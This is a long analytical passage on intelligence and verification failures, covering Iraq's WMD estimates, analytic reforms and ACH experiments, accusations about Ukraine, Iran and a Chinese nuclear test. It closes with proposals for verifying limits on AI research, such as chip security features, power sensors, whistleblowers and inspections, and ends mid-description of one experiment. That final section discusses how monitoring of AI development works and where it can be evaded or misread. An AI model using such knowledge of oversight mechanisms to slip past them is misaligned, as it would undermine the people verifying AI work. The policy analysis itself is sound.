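The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the agencies' main judgments were overstated or unsupported by the intelligence. It blamed "group think" among analysts who assumed Iraq had prohibited weapons. The WMD Commission, chaired by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, gave a similar explanation. It accepted that information was hard to get, since the United States had no embassy in Baghdad and only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop nuclear work. But it thought the agencies could have come "much closer" to the truth, and found that they had collected too little, tested their sources poorly and failed to tell policymakers how thin the evidence was.

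Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from the technical errors over the tubes and the failure to check Curveball. The timing also supports it. The CIA decided in April 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges, five months before the September 11 attacks and nearly two years before the war. Pressure to justify an invasion can hardly have caused that judgment, though it may have made the CIA less willing to reconsider it.

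### Political pressure

Critics replied that the analysts did not work in isolation. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), researchers at that think tank listed five signs of unusual pressure:

- Vice President Cheney had visited the CIA repeatedly.
- Officials had demanded the raw intelligence behind the analysts' conclusions.
- The agencies had written the October estimate very fast.
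- The estimate contained many dissents, although its purpose was to state a consensus.
- Political appointees at the Pentagon had set up their own intelligence operation.

The researchers said that the change between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The haste and the dissents they cited are weaker signs of it. The senators' late request for the estimate explains the haste, and the dissents show that some agencies felt free to disagree. Cheney's visits and the Pentagon operation are harder to dismiss, although the Senate committee found no evidence in 2004 that the visits had changed the assessments.

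Cirincione (2005), in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, attacked the WMD Commission for not questioning Bush or Cheney, or apparently any other senior official outside the intelligence agencies. It had also not examined the intelligence work of Douglas Feith, the Pentagon under secretary who had earlier defended the Yellow Rain charge. Cirincione pointed to two CIA analysts who lost their posts after pressing for a reassessment, one of the claims based on Curveball and the other of the chemical weapons charge. The commission called this bad management. Both cases date from after the invasion, so they cannot explain the 2002 estimate, but they show what could happen to an analyst who questioned it.

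His best argument was that the same managers, using the same methods, had made more cautious estimates from 1998 to 2001. He asked why bad methods would suddenly cause such large errors in 2002. New evidence explains only part of the change. The tubes and most of Curveball's reports arrived in 2000 and 2001, but the agencies became more certain in 2002 without learning much more about either. September 11 had also made officials less willing to tolerate a small chance of disaster, which could have made analysts more alarmist even if nobody pressured them.

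The clearest sign of political influence is that the Energy Department accepted the nuclear charge even though it dissented on the tubes. According to the commission, a senior intelligence officer said this position "made sense politically but not substantively." Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, later argued that such influence was often indirect. He wrote that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts knew which conclusions it would welcome.

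The commission and its critics used partly different tests. The commission asked analysts whether pressure had made them change a judgment, and they all said no. But an analyst who had given in might also say no, because she was embarrassed or had not noticed, so these denials are fairly weak evidence. The commission conceded that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom." So both sides accept that doubts were unwelcome. They disagree about whether this changed the estimate and whether the administration or the agencies' managers were mainly responsible.

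The agencies' other judgments count against the stronger versions of the pressure theory. The administration also wanted evidence of close ties between Saddam and al-Qaeda, but Jervis notes that the American and British agencies correctly judged these ties to be minimal. They also warned that Iraq would be very hard to govern after Saddam. If pressure alone could produce the answers that leaders wanted, it should have done so in these cases too. It may have had more effect on the weapons question because analysts already believed the charge.

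Jervis thought people used the word "politicization" too readily. In an article summarized in the Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, he asked how an outsider could distinguish a politician who wanted analysts to check their work from one who demanded a different answer. He suspected that people usually decide based on their own side in the policy debate.

### Iraq's record, and Jervis's argument

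Defenders of the agencies put much of the blame on Saddam, arguing that analysts could hardly have concluded, given his record, that he had disarmed. They also pointed out that other major intelligence services had made the same mistake. The commission only partly agreed. Saddam's record explains why analysts suspected him, but not why they misstated the thickness of a centrifuge wall. The agreement among intelligence services is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they shared some sources, including Curveball.

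In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis accepted many of the criticisms of the agencies' methods but doubted that better methods would have led to the right answer. He thought careful analysts would have expressed less confidence and admitted how much they were inferring, but would probably still have judged that Iraq had banned weapons, because this explained Saddam's behavior better than any alternative that seemed plausible at the time. He and the commission agreed that the analysts had been too certain, but disagreed about how much closer to the truth good analysis could have come.

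Jervis's argument is convincing for chemical weapons. Even without the doubtful satellite images, analysts would have had evidence from Iraq's past use of such weapons, its missing stocks and its obstruction. The argument is less convincing for the nuclear charge, which depended mainly on the tubes. The State Department's intelligence bureau had the same evidence as the other agencies in 2002 and found the nuclear case unconvincing. Jervis's argument also applies better to October 2002 than to March 2003, when ElBaradei's findings gave the agencies a strong reason to reconsider.

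### The British inquiries and hindsight

Butler concluded that British officials had relied on the intelligence more heavily than it justified. He criticized the government's September 2002 dossier for mentioning, without explanation, a report that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. But he considered the British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa well founded, because it rested on intelligence besides the forged papers.

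Chilcot's team published its report in July 2016. It found that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that war was therefore "not a last resort." It did not decide whether the war was legal. The report also describes a source who told Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, about glass spheres filled with poison gas. MI6 found the source credible, but noticed that the spheres were remarkably similar to a weapon in the Hollywood film *The Rock*.

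Jervis thought the report valuable for its detail but found few surprises in it. He questioned whether diplomacy is ever exhausted, and doubted that more inspections could have definitively proved that Saddam had disarmed. But he thought they would have come closer to exposing Saddam's "bizarre double game" and posed a major challenge for Britain and the United States.

Jervis also warned about hindsight. Chilcot's team said it had not relied on hindsight, but Jervis replied that nobody would have held such an inquiry if the war had gone well. If the Americans had found active weapons programs, few people would have cared that analysts had trusted bad sources or sounded too certain. Governments mostly investigate intelligence that turns out wrong, so nobody knows how often the same careless methods produce an estimate that happens to be right.

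## Reforms of intelligence analysis and later accusations, 2004 to 2026

After the Iraq inquiries, the American government set out to change how its analysts worked. It could require them to say how good their evidence was, even though better evidence from closed countries was hard to get.

### Confidence, sources and dissent

In December 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence and made the director responsible for seeing that the agencies considered alternative explanations. The director's office issued common standards for analysts in 2007 and revised them in 2015.

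Under these standards, analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and the standards define "likely" as 55% to 80% and "almost certain" as 95% to 99%, among other terms. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. An analyst may think a secret program likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one source whom nobody has met.

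Another reform now requires the heads of agencies that collected reports used in a National Intelligence Estimate to assess in writing how credible their sources are. This rule would have forced the Defense Intelligence Agency to do more than pass on Curveball's stories, though it would not catch every liar.

Several agencies dissented in 2002, but some of their objections appeared far from the main conclusions. Agencies now try to put major disagreements, and the reasons for them, in the key judgments, where busy readers will see them.

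A November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program illustrates the new format. In 2005 the agencies had expressed high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They now had high confidence that it had halted its weapons work in the autumn of 2003, and moderate confidence that it had not resumed. The key judgments included the Energy Department's reservation that it was only moderately confident the halt covered the whole program. The published version also set the old conclusions beside the new ones. Critics objected that a footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" narrowly, as weapon design and secret enrichment, and left out the enrichment that Iran had declared. Their criticism of the presentation was fair, since many readers took the headline finding to mean that the danger had passed.

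Besides these rules on how analysts present a judgment, reformers wanted to change how analysts reach one. Jack Davis, the CIA veteran whose essay Bruce introduced, thought that no amount of warning could protect even experienced analysts from bias. He cited a comparison with optical illusions, which still fool people who know what they are looking at. He therefore favored structured methods, though he admitted that it took him some 20 years to appreciate them fully.

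Davis also proposed a rule for assigning blame after a failure. He would blame analysts who neglected a method in regular use, managers who let other priorities displace a good method, and leaders who blocked a good method for political reasons. If no available method would have given the right answer, he would blame history. Under that rule, Jervis would blame history for much of the error about Iraq's chemical weapons.

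### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

The best-known structured method is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The US government included it in a 2009 manual for analysts, and Britain's defense ministry in a 2013 handbook. Its core is the table of explanations and evidence, but the full procedure has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable explanations, preferably with colleagues who disagree.
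2. List the evidence and arguments, including things that ought to be there and are not.
3. Put both lists into the table and, one item at a time, mark whether the evidence is consistent with each explanation.
4. Remove the items that fit every explanation equally well, and reconsider the list of explanations.
5. Tentatively favor the explanation with the least evidence against it.
6. Find the few items on which the result depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or forged.
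7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

Iraq's aluminum tubes make a short example.

| Evidence | Rockets | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy could withstand a rotor's speed | Consistent | Consistent |
| Iraq bought through middlemen | Consistent | Consistent |
| Size and alloy matched Iraq's declared rocket | Consistent | Inconsistent |
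| No known orders for end caps or bearings | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Tolerances tighter than most rockets need | Weakly inconsistent | Consistent |

Step 4 removes the top two rows. That leaves two serious marks against the centrifuge explanation and one weak mark against the rocket explanation. The exercise would also have required the CIA to give rockets a column and look up the rockets' dimensions.

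But the table is only as reliable as its ratings, and the procedure would not prevent an analyst who suspected a cover story from marking the matching dimensions as consistent with centrifuges. The method also doesn't account for base rates. The row-by-row layout makes it easy to count related items separately, so Curveball's reports could have filled a hundred rows.

### What the experiments found

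*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) described an experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly chose half of the analysts, gave them a half-day of ACH training, and told them to use the method. The other half received the training only after the experiment.

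The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke, along with how common each fact was in each tribe. Bayes' theorem, treating the facts as independent, gives the following answer:

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
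| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how strongly the facts alone favor that tribe. The result is about 1.6 for Acanda and 1.5 for Conda, so the facts support the two almost equally. Conda is the better answer because it has six times as many people, a difference that an analyst who ignores base rates would overlook.

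| What the analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were most diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the facts consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

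The groups in the right-hand column vary in size because the researchers could not score every step for every untrained analyst. ACH helped people notice evidence and consider its value, but it did not help them find the answer. In the trained group, 36% chose correctly, compared with 33% of the untrained group and the 25% expected from guessing. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

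In ACH's defense, only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed its central rule and counted only the evidence against each explanation. Most also counted the supporting evidence. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an organization teaches ACH in a morning, not how well the method works when applied correctly. But organizations also depart from the method. According to Dhami and colleagues, the British handbook tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be if each explanation were true and then add up the scores. This improves on Heuer's question because likelihood ratios compare these same probabilities, but adding scores is not equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

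The task also gave ACH little chance to show its most plausible benefit, because the researchers supplied all four explanations and nobody had a reason to favor a tribe beforehand. The agencies misjudged Iraq partly because they hardly considered some explanations. Dhami and colleagues reply that real cases are messier and should be harder for ACH. Both arguments are reasonable, and only experiments that leave out an explanation could decide between them.

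Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, had already analyzed the probabilities that the same analysts gave and found that the untrained group was slightly more accurate. Because both papers describe one experiment, they count as one piece of evidence against ACH. Mandel and colleagues did reduce the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging the analysts' answers.

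Other tests have been small and mostly discouraging. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis. Martha Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. In 2020 Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared ACH with a step-by-step version of Bayes' theorem. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with related pieces of evidence.

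ACH has therefore not been shown to improve accuracy. It may still be worth using as a record, because outsiders can see from the table which explanations an analyst considered and how she rated each item of evidence. The result for Bayes' theorem also shows that people can know the odds rule and still apply it badly.

### Russia's charge about laboratories in Ukraine, 2022

These reforms did not apply to Russia. In March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian defense ministry accused Ukraine and the United States of carrying out military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories. It published documents in which laboratory staff recorded, on the day of the invasion, orders to destroy dangerous germs, and argued that the staff had been getting rid of evidence.

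The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy its pathogen stocks to prevent accidental releases. Laboratories in the path of an army would want to do that whether they were studying weapons or testing for cholera, so the orders to destroy the stocks did not help show which work the laboratories were doing.

Russia also stressed that the money came from the Pentagon. The United States had openly supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites under a program that grew out of efforts to secure old Soviet weapons. Russia later cited a Ukrainian company's question about fitting a Turkish drone with a sprayer, and an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes. Farmers also use sprayers, and a patent does not show that anyone built the device.

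Russia's complaint had some substance. The US Department of Defense was paying for work on dangerous germs near Russia's border, and the Biological Weapons Convention provides no routine inspections that might have reassured Russia. The United States had rejected a draft agreement on such inspections in 2001. These facts were a reason to ask questions about the work, but Russia presented them as proof of its accusation.

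The convention lets members call a consultative meeting, and Russia did so. It was the second formal meeting of this kind, after one Cuba called in 1997 when it accused the United States of spraying a crop pest. The members met in Geneva in August and September 2022, heard the American and Ukrainian replies, and could not agree on a conclusion.

Russia then became the first member to use the convention's other remedy, a complaint to the Security Council. It proposed a commission of the Council's members. On November 2 only China joined Russia in voting for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. UN disarmament officials had told the Council several times that they knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine, but that they had no mandate or capacity to investigate.

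A commission that included both Russia and the United States would hardly have been impartial. But rejecting it left the charge without a formal verdict, and Russia could go on repeating it. The evidence Russia published does not support the charge, because none of it was clearly more likely to come from a weapons program than from public health laboratories.

### Iran before and after the strikes of June 2025

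Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to weaponize its enriched uranium and could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. The Israeli military said it had intelligence that Iran had made real progress on bomb components.

Netanyahu was right about the uranium. Two weeks earlier, the IAEA had reported that Iran held 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% usually used in weapons. By the agency's rule of thumb, about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for nine. It had no convincing civilian need for so much. On June 12, the IAEA's board had voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was breaking its obligations to the inspectors. Much of that dispute concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency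 linked to work that ended in the early 2000s.

The evidence that Iran was building a weapon was much weaker. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had told the Senate that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building one and that its leader had not reauthorized the program suspended in 2003. The IAEA's report in May found no credible sign of a current secret program like the old one. After the attack, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

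President Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony, saying "I don't care what she said." She then stated that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. This didn't contradict what she had said in March, because it described only what Iran could do. But she said it a week into the war, when it could easily be taken as support for the claim that Iran had decided to finish a weapon.

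Israel replied that inspectors and American analysts could easily miss a few scientists doing calculations and testing components, because such work needs no large buildings. Iran had hidden such work before, and a government that waited for proof might get it too late. This is a strong argument for worrying about the stockpile, but it is not evidence that Iran had taken the steps Netanyahu described. Israel did not publish the intelligence he relied on.

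Iran said that its program was peaceful, that its leader had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and that it had increased enrichment after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement. A government could have increased enrichment because it wanted a bomb, the option of building one later, or leverage in negotiations.

The American intelligence agencies did better than in 2002. They publicly distinguished Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon from a decision to build one, although the president disagreed. Their assessment made little difference to policy, since the United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, 2025.

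The attacks also made it harder to check the charge that Iran was already working on a weapon before June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. Israel and the United States struck again on February 28, 2026, beginning a six-week war. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, a ceasefire followed on April 8 without a final settlement. The charge remains unresolved. If Iran did decide to build a weapon now, that would be weak evidence of its earlier plans, because the attacks have given it a new reason to want one.

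### The alleged Chinese test of June 22, 2020

The latest American accusation concerns a tremor too small to feel at a distance. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and it is not in force. Its organization, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations.

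On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT, according to the text of his speech in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026). He said that China hid its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy shakes the surrounding rock.

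*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. The State Department was more careful in 2019, when it expressed "concerns" and said China had probably carried out "tests or experiments" related to nuclear weapons in 2018. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* adds that the department's 2020 report mentioned China blocking access to data from monitoring sensors.

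Eleven days after the speech, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan had come from China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles from the station. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion."

### What the monitors reported

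On the day of DiNanno's speech, CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time of the alleged test, and that closer analysis had not changed that finding. China's ambassador in Vienna said this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026).

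The network can reliably identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, decoupling in hard rock could reduce an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion of 400 tons would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The network would probably not have identified such a test, so its failure to identify one is very weak evidence that none took place.

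On February 17, after Yeaw had given the time of the alleged explosion, the CTBTO said that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged explosion. It could not confidently determine their cause from its data alone. This was compatible with its earlier statement, because a station can record a tremor whose cause nobody can identify. The CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart, which does not fit well with Yeaw's description of a "singular explosion," although estimates for such weak signals are rough.

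NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also detected a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same minute. Explosions push outward in all directions and tend to produce strong compressional waves, while earthquakes involve sliding rock and usually produce stronger shear waves. The signal had relatively strong compressional waves, which favors an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar, especially when only one good station records it, and said that it could not locate the source precisely. Liang reports that NORSAR concluded it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

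In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, another seismologist, Kitov (2026), looked for other weak events in the region as a rough comparison. Routine processing misses many such events, so he searched the network's data again for signals shaped like those of known past events nearby. The search covered three days and an area roughly 750 kilometers across, and it found 30 weak events, 12 of them on June 22. Their timing suggested that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. Analysts have not reviewed these automatic detections one by one, but the results indicate that small tremors occur somewhere in the region every day. A tremor from inside the test site would be much stronger evidence of a test, so the uncertainty about the location matters.

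Even proof of an explosion would not prove a nuclear test, because mines and governments testing their monitoring equipment also set off ordinary explosives. On September 30, 2026, the United States carried out an underground experiment with such explosives to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). A foreign seismometer close enough to record a blast like this would register an explosion even though no nuclear test had taken place.

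### The American and Chinese cases

Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They call the result inconclusive because China could have used another part of the site or a tunnel that was already finished. They also note that Lop Nur is in a salt lake area, and salt is the best material for decoupling. But Liang points out that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. Kitov warns that hard rock can crack and let radioactive gas escape.

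The strongest evidence for the charge may be secret. *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* lists what American intelligence might have: pictures of a containment vessel, intercepted conversations between weapons scientists, or radioactive particles collected by aircraft. Officials have not said whether they have any of these. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts understand the old data. That would be an innocent explanation for why the government sounded more certain in 2026 than before.

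China also had a motive to test, because it is expanding its arsenal quickly and has carried out far fewer tests than the United States. Liang notes that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and that somewhat larger ones could help confirm new designs. But every nuclear power with new weapons to develop has this motive, so it is weak evidence of a particular test.

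Chinese officials say that the United States invented the charge as a pretext for resuming its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno turned to the alleged Chinese test immediately after recalling that announcement. This gives outsiders reason to want evidence beyond an official's word, but it has no bearing on what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

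China could also have committed a violation by accident. An experiment is permitted only if the nuclear material never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that this line is hard to draw in practice and that experiments can cross it unintentionally. An American safety test in 1957 unexpectedly produced an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. If something similar happened in China, DiNanno would be right that there was a nuclear explosion but might be wrong about its purpose.

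DiNanno said that his government "is aware" of the Chinese tests. He gave no level of confidence, did not describe the sources and mentioned no dissent. The rules adopted after Iraq require American analysts to address all three in a formal estimate, but those rules do not apply to speeches by policymakers. Outsiders cannot tell whether his secret evidence is good.

The charge is unresolved, though better data could settle it. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, thinks Chinese seismologists must have much more detailed recordings from their national earthquake network. Releasing them would reveal far less than a visit to the test site. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, stressed in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) that the monitoring stations were never meant to work alone. The treaty also provides for clarification between governments and on-site inspections,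 but neither is formally available until it enters into force. In September 2026 American officials were raising their doubts with China in quiet talks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

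## Proposals to verify limits on AI research, 2023 to 2026

Foreign seismic stations can record the tremor from an underground explosion whether or not the government responsible cooperates. AI research produces no comparable signal, so outsiders who want to know what a company's AI agents have been working on depend largely on the company's own records.

This matters most for automated AI research, in which AI agents do much of the work of studying and developing AI systems. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no international agreement in force that limits it. But American legislators and the heads of AI companies have begun to propose limits, and since 2023 researchers have been working out how inspectors might check them.

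### The limits under discussion

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI on September 23, 2026, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It has not become law. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

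In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, notes that the bill does not define recursive self-improvement. Instead, the bill bans any system with one of six listed traits, such as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

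A rule about capacity would spare inspectors from judging a company's intent, but it would be broad. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI," so by their own account the ban would cover systems already in use. If legislators allowed those systems and banned only some uses, inspectors would again have to judge intent.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first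 limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a company broke the agreement.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures, offered to collaborate, and agreed that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thought the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable. It does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kaplan expected a limit based on this measure to push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Inspectors would then need another way to check that stage.

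*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

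One outside evaluation has already shown that such evidence can be hard to read even when a developer is cooperating and nobody is accusing it of breaking a treaty. The nonprofit METR, which had a high level of access, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. But it also reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations," and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

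### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how governments had verified compliance with three kinds of agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and test bans. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind had no known major failure and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems had missed secret programs, most notably Iraq's before 1991. Baker concluded that governments could manage the main difficulties of verifying limits on large-scale AI training, but would first have to develop ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited system to expand later.

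In his summary of this record, Baker counted missed violations but not false accusations. A count of missed violations cannot by itself show that a system is accurate, because inspectors who accused every country would also miss none. National intelligence agencies made the mistaken charges about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and Kumchang-ri in 1998, and such agencies also supply tips to nuclear inspectors.

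Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, paid more attention to doubtful evidence. They proposed six layers of checks on any use of thousands of AI chips for months:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

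The paper's appendix on ambiguous findings suggested focused investigation, wider access and precautionary pauses. The paper also noted that rewards for whistleblowers could invite fake allegations, and proposed paying only for independently confirmed claims.

The layers are meant to be largely independent, so an operator who fooled one would probably not fool the rest. This protects well against missed violations but is less useful in a dispute about purpose. A chip's security features and a power sensor can both confirm that a training run took place, but the company may never have denied that.

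Baker and colleagues also considered what to conclude when a government refuses to cooperate. Verifiers could presume that it is hiding a real violation, as they sometimes do in nuclear matters, or they could treat the refusal as a separate breach of procedure. Iraq's case favors the second approach, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors but was not hiding stocks of chemical or biological weapons in 2003.

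Also in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody could yet verify rules about computing in data centers, but that governments could do so after about five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. One section covers the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims, which Iraq faced in 2003 when it could not prove that it had no hidden weapons. Another covers how certain a verifier must be.

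### Restricting research as well as chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

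The United States and China would lead the coalition, sit on its governing council and carry out their own verification. If one accused the other, the council would therefore include both accuser and accused. The Security Council was in a similar position in 2022, when Russia brought its complaint about laboratories in Ukraine.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) then asked how governments could check compliance with the research rules. Scher cited an estimate that developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or the equivalent, for around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight chips are well under the draft treaty's limit of 16, so monitoring large facilities would not be enough to control such work.

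Scher listed 28 possible mechanisms, including search warrants, sting operations and a requirement to register research plans in advance. For companies that declare themselves to inspectors, he favored automated methods, such as having an AI review all their code. In his example, the AI reports that "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research." An engineer could check whether the algorithm is new, but whether it is restricted depends on the wording of the agreement, which Scher deliberately left open.

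He was more cautious about testing models for unexplained gains in ability, which he said could only "indicate a need for further investigation." He also warned that governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression, and that badly designed restrictions could damage legitimate research. But he said little about how often the mechanisms would produce false alarms, or how an accused company could contest a finding.

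In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari drew on data about 33 arms control treaties. They argued that governments tend not to demand a formal challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector, and proposed that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. Automatic inspections might also reduce false accusations, since inspectors could start before any government had staked its reputation on a charge. But they left open how to calibrate the triggers, and overly sensitive ones would send inspectors after many harmless anomalies. They also thought dual use would be a harder problem for AI, because the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, whereas sarin has no civilian use.

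*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a pause in AI development in which computing power keeps growing, so a secret project could catch up with the most advanced existing systems in less and less time. The longer the pause lasted, the less time other governments might have to investigate an ambiguous finding before they had to respond.

### A measured false-alarm rate

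Most of these proposals give no figures for false alarms. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured false alarms in a small experiment. He clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software learned the current's pattern during declared work (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle), then flagged anything that looked different.

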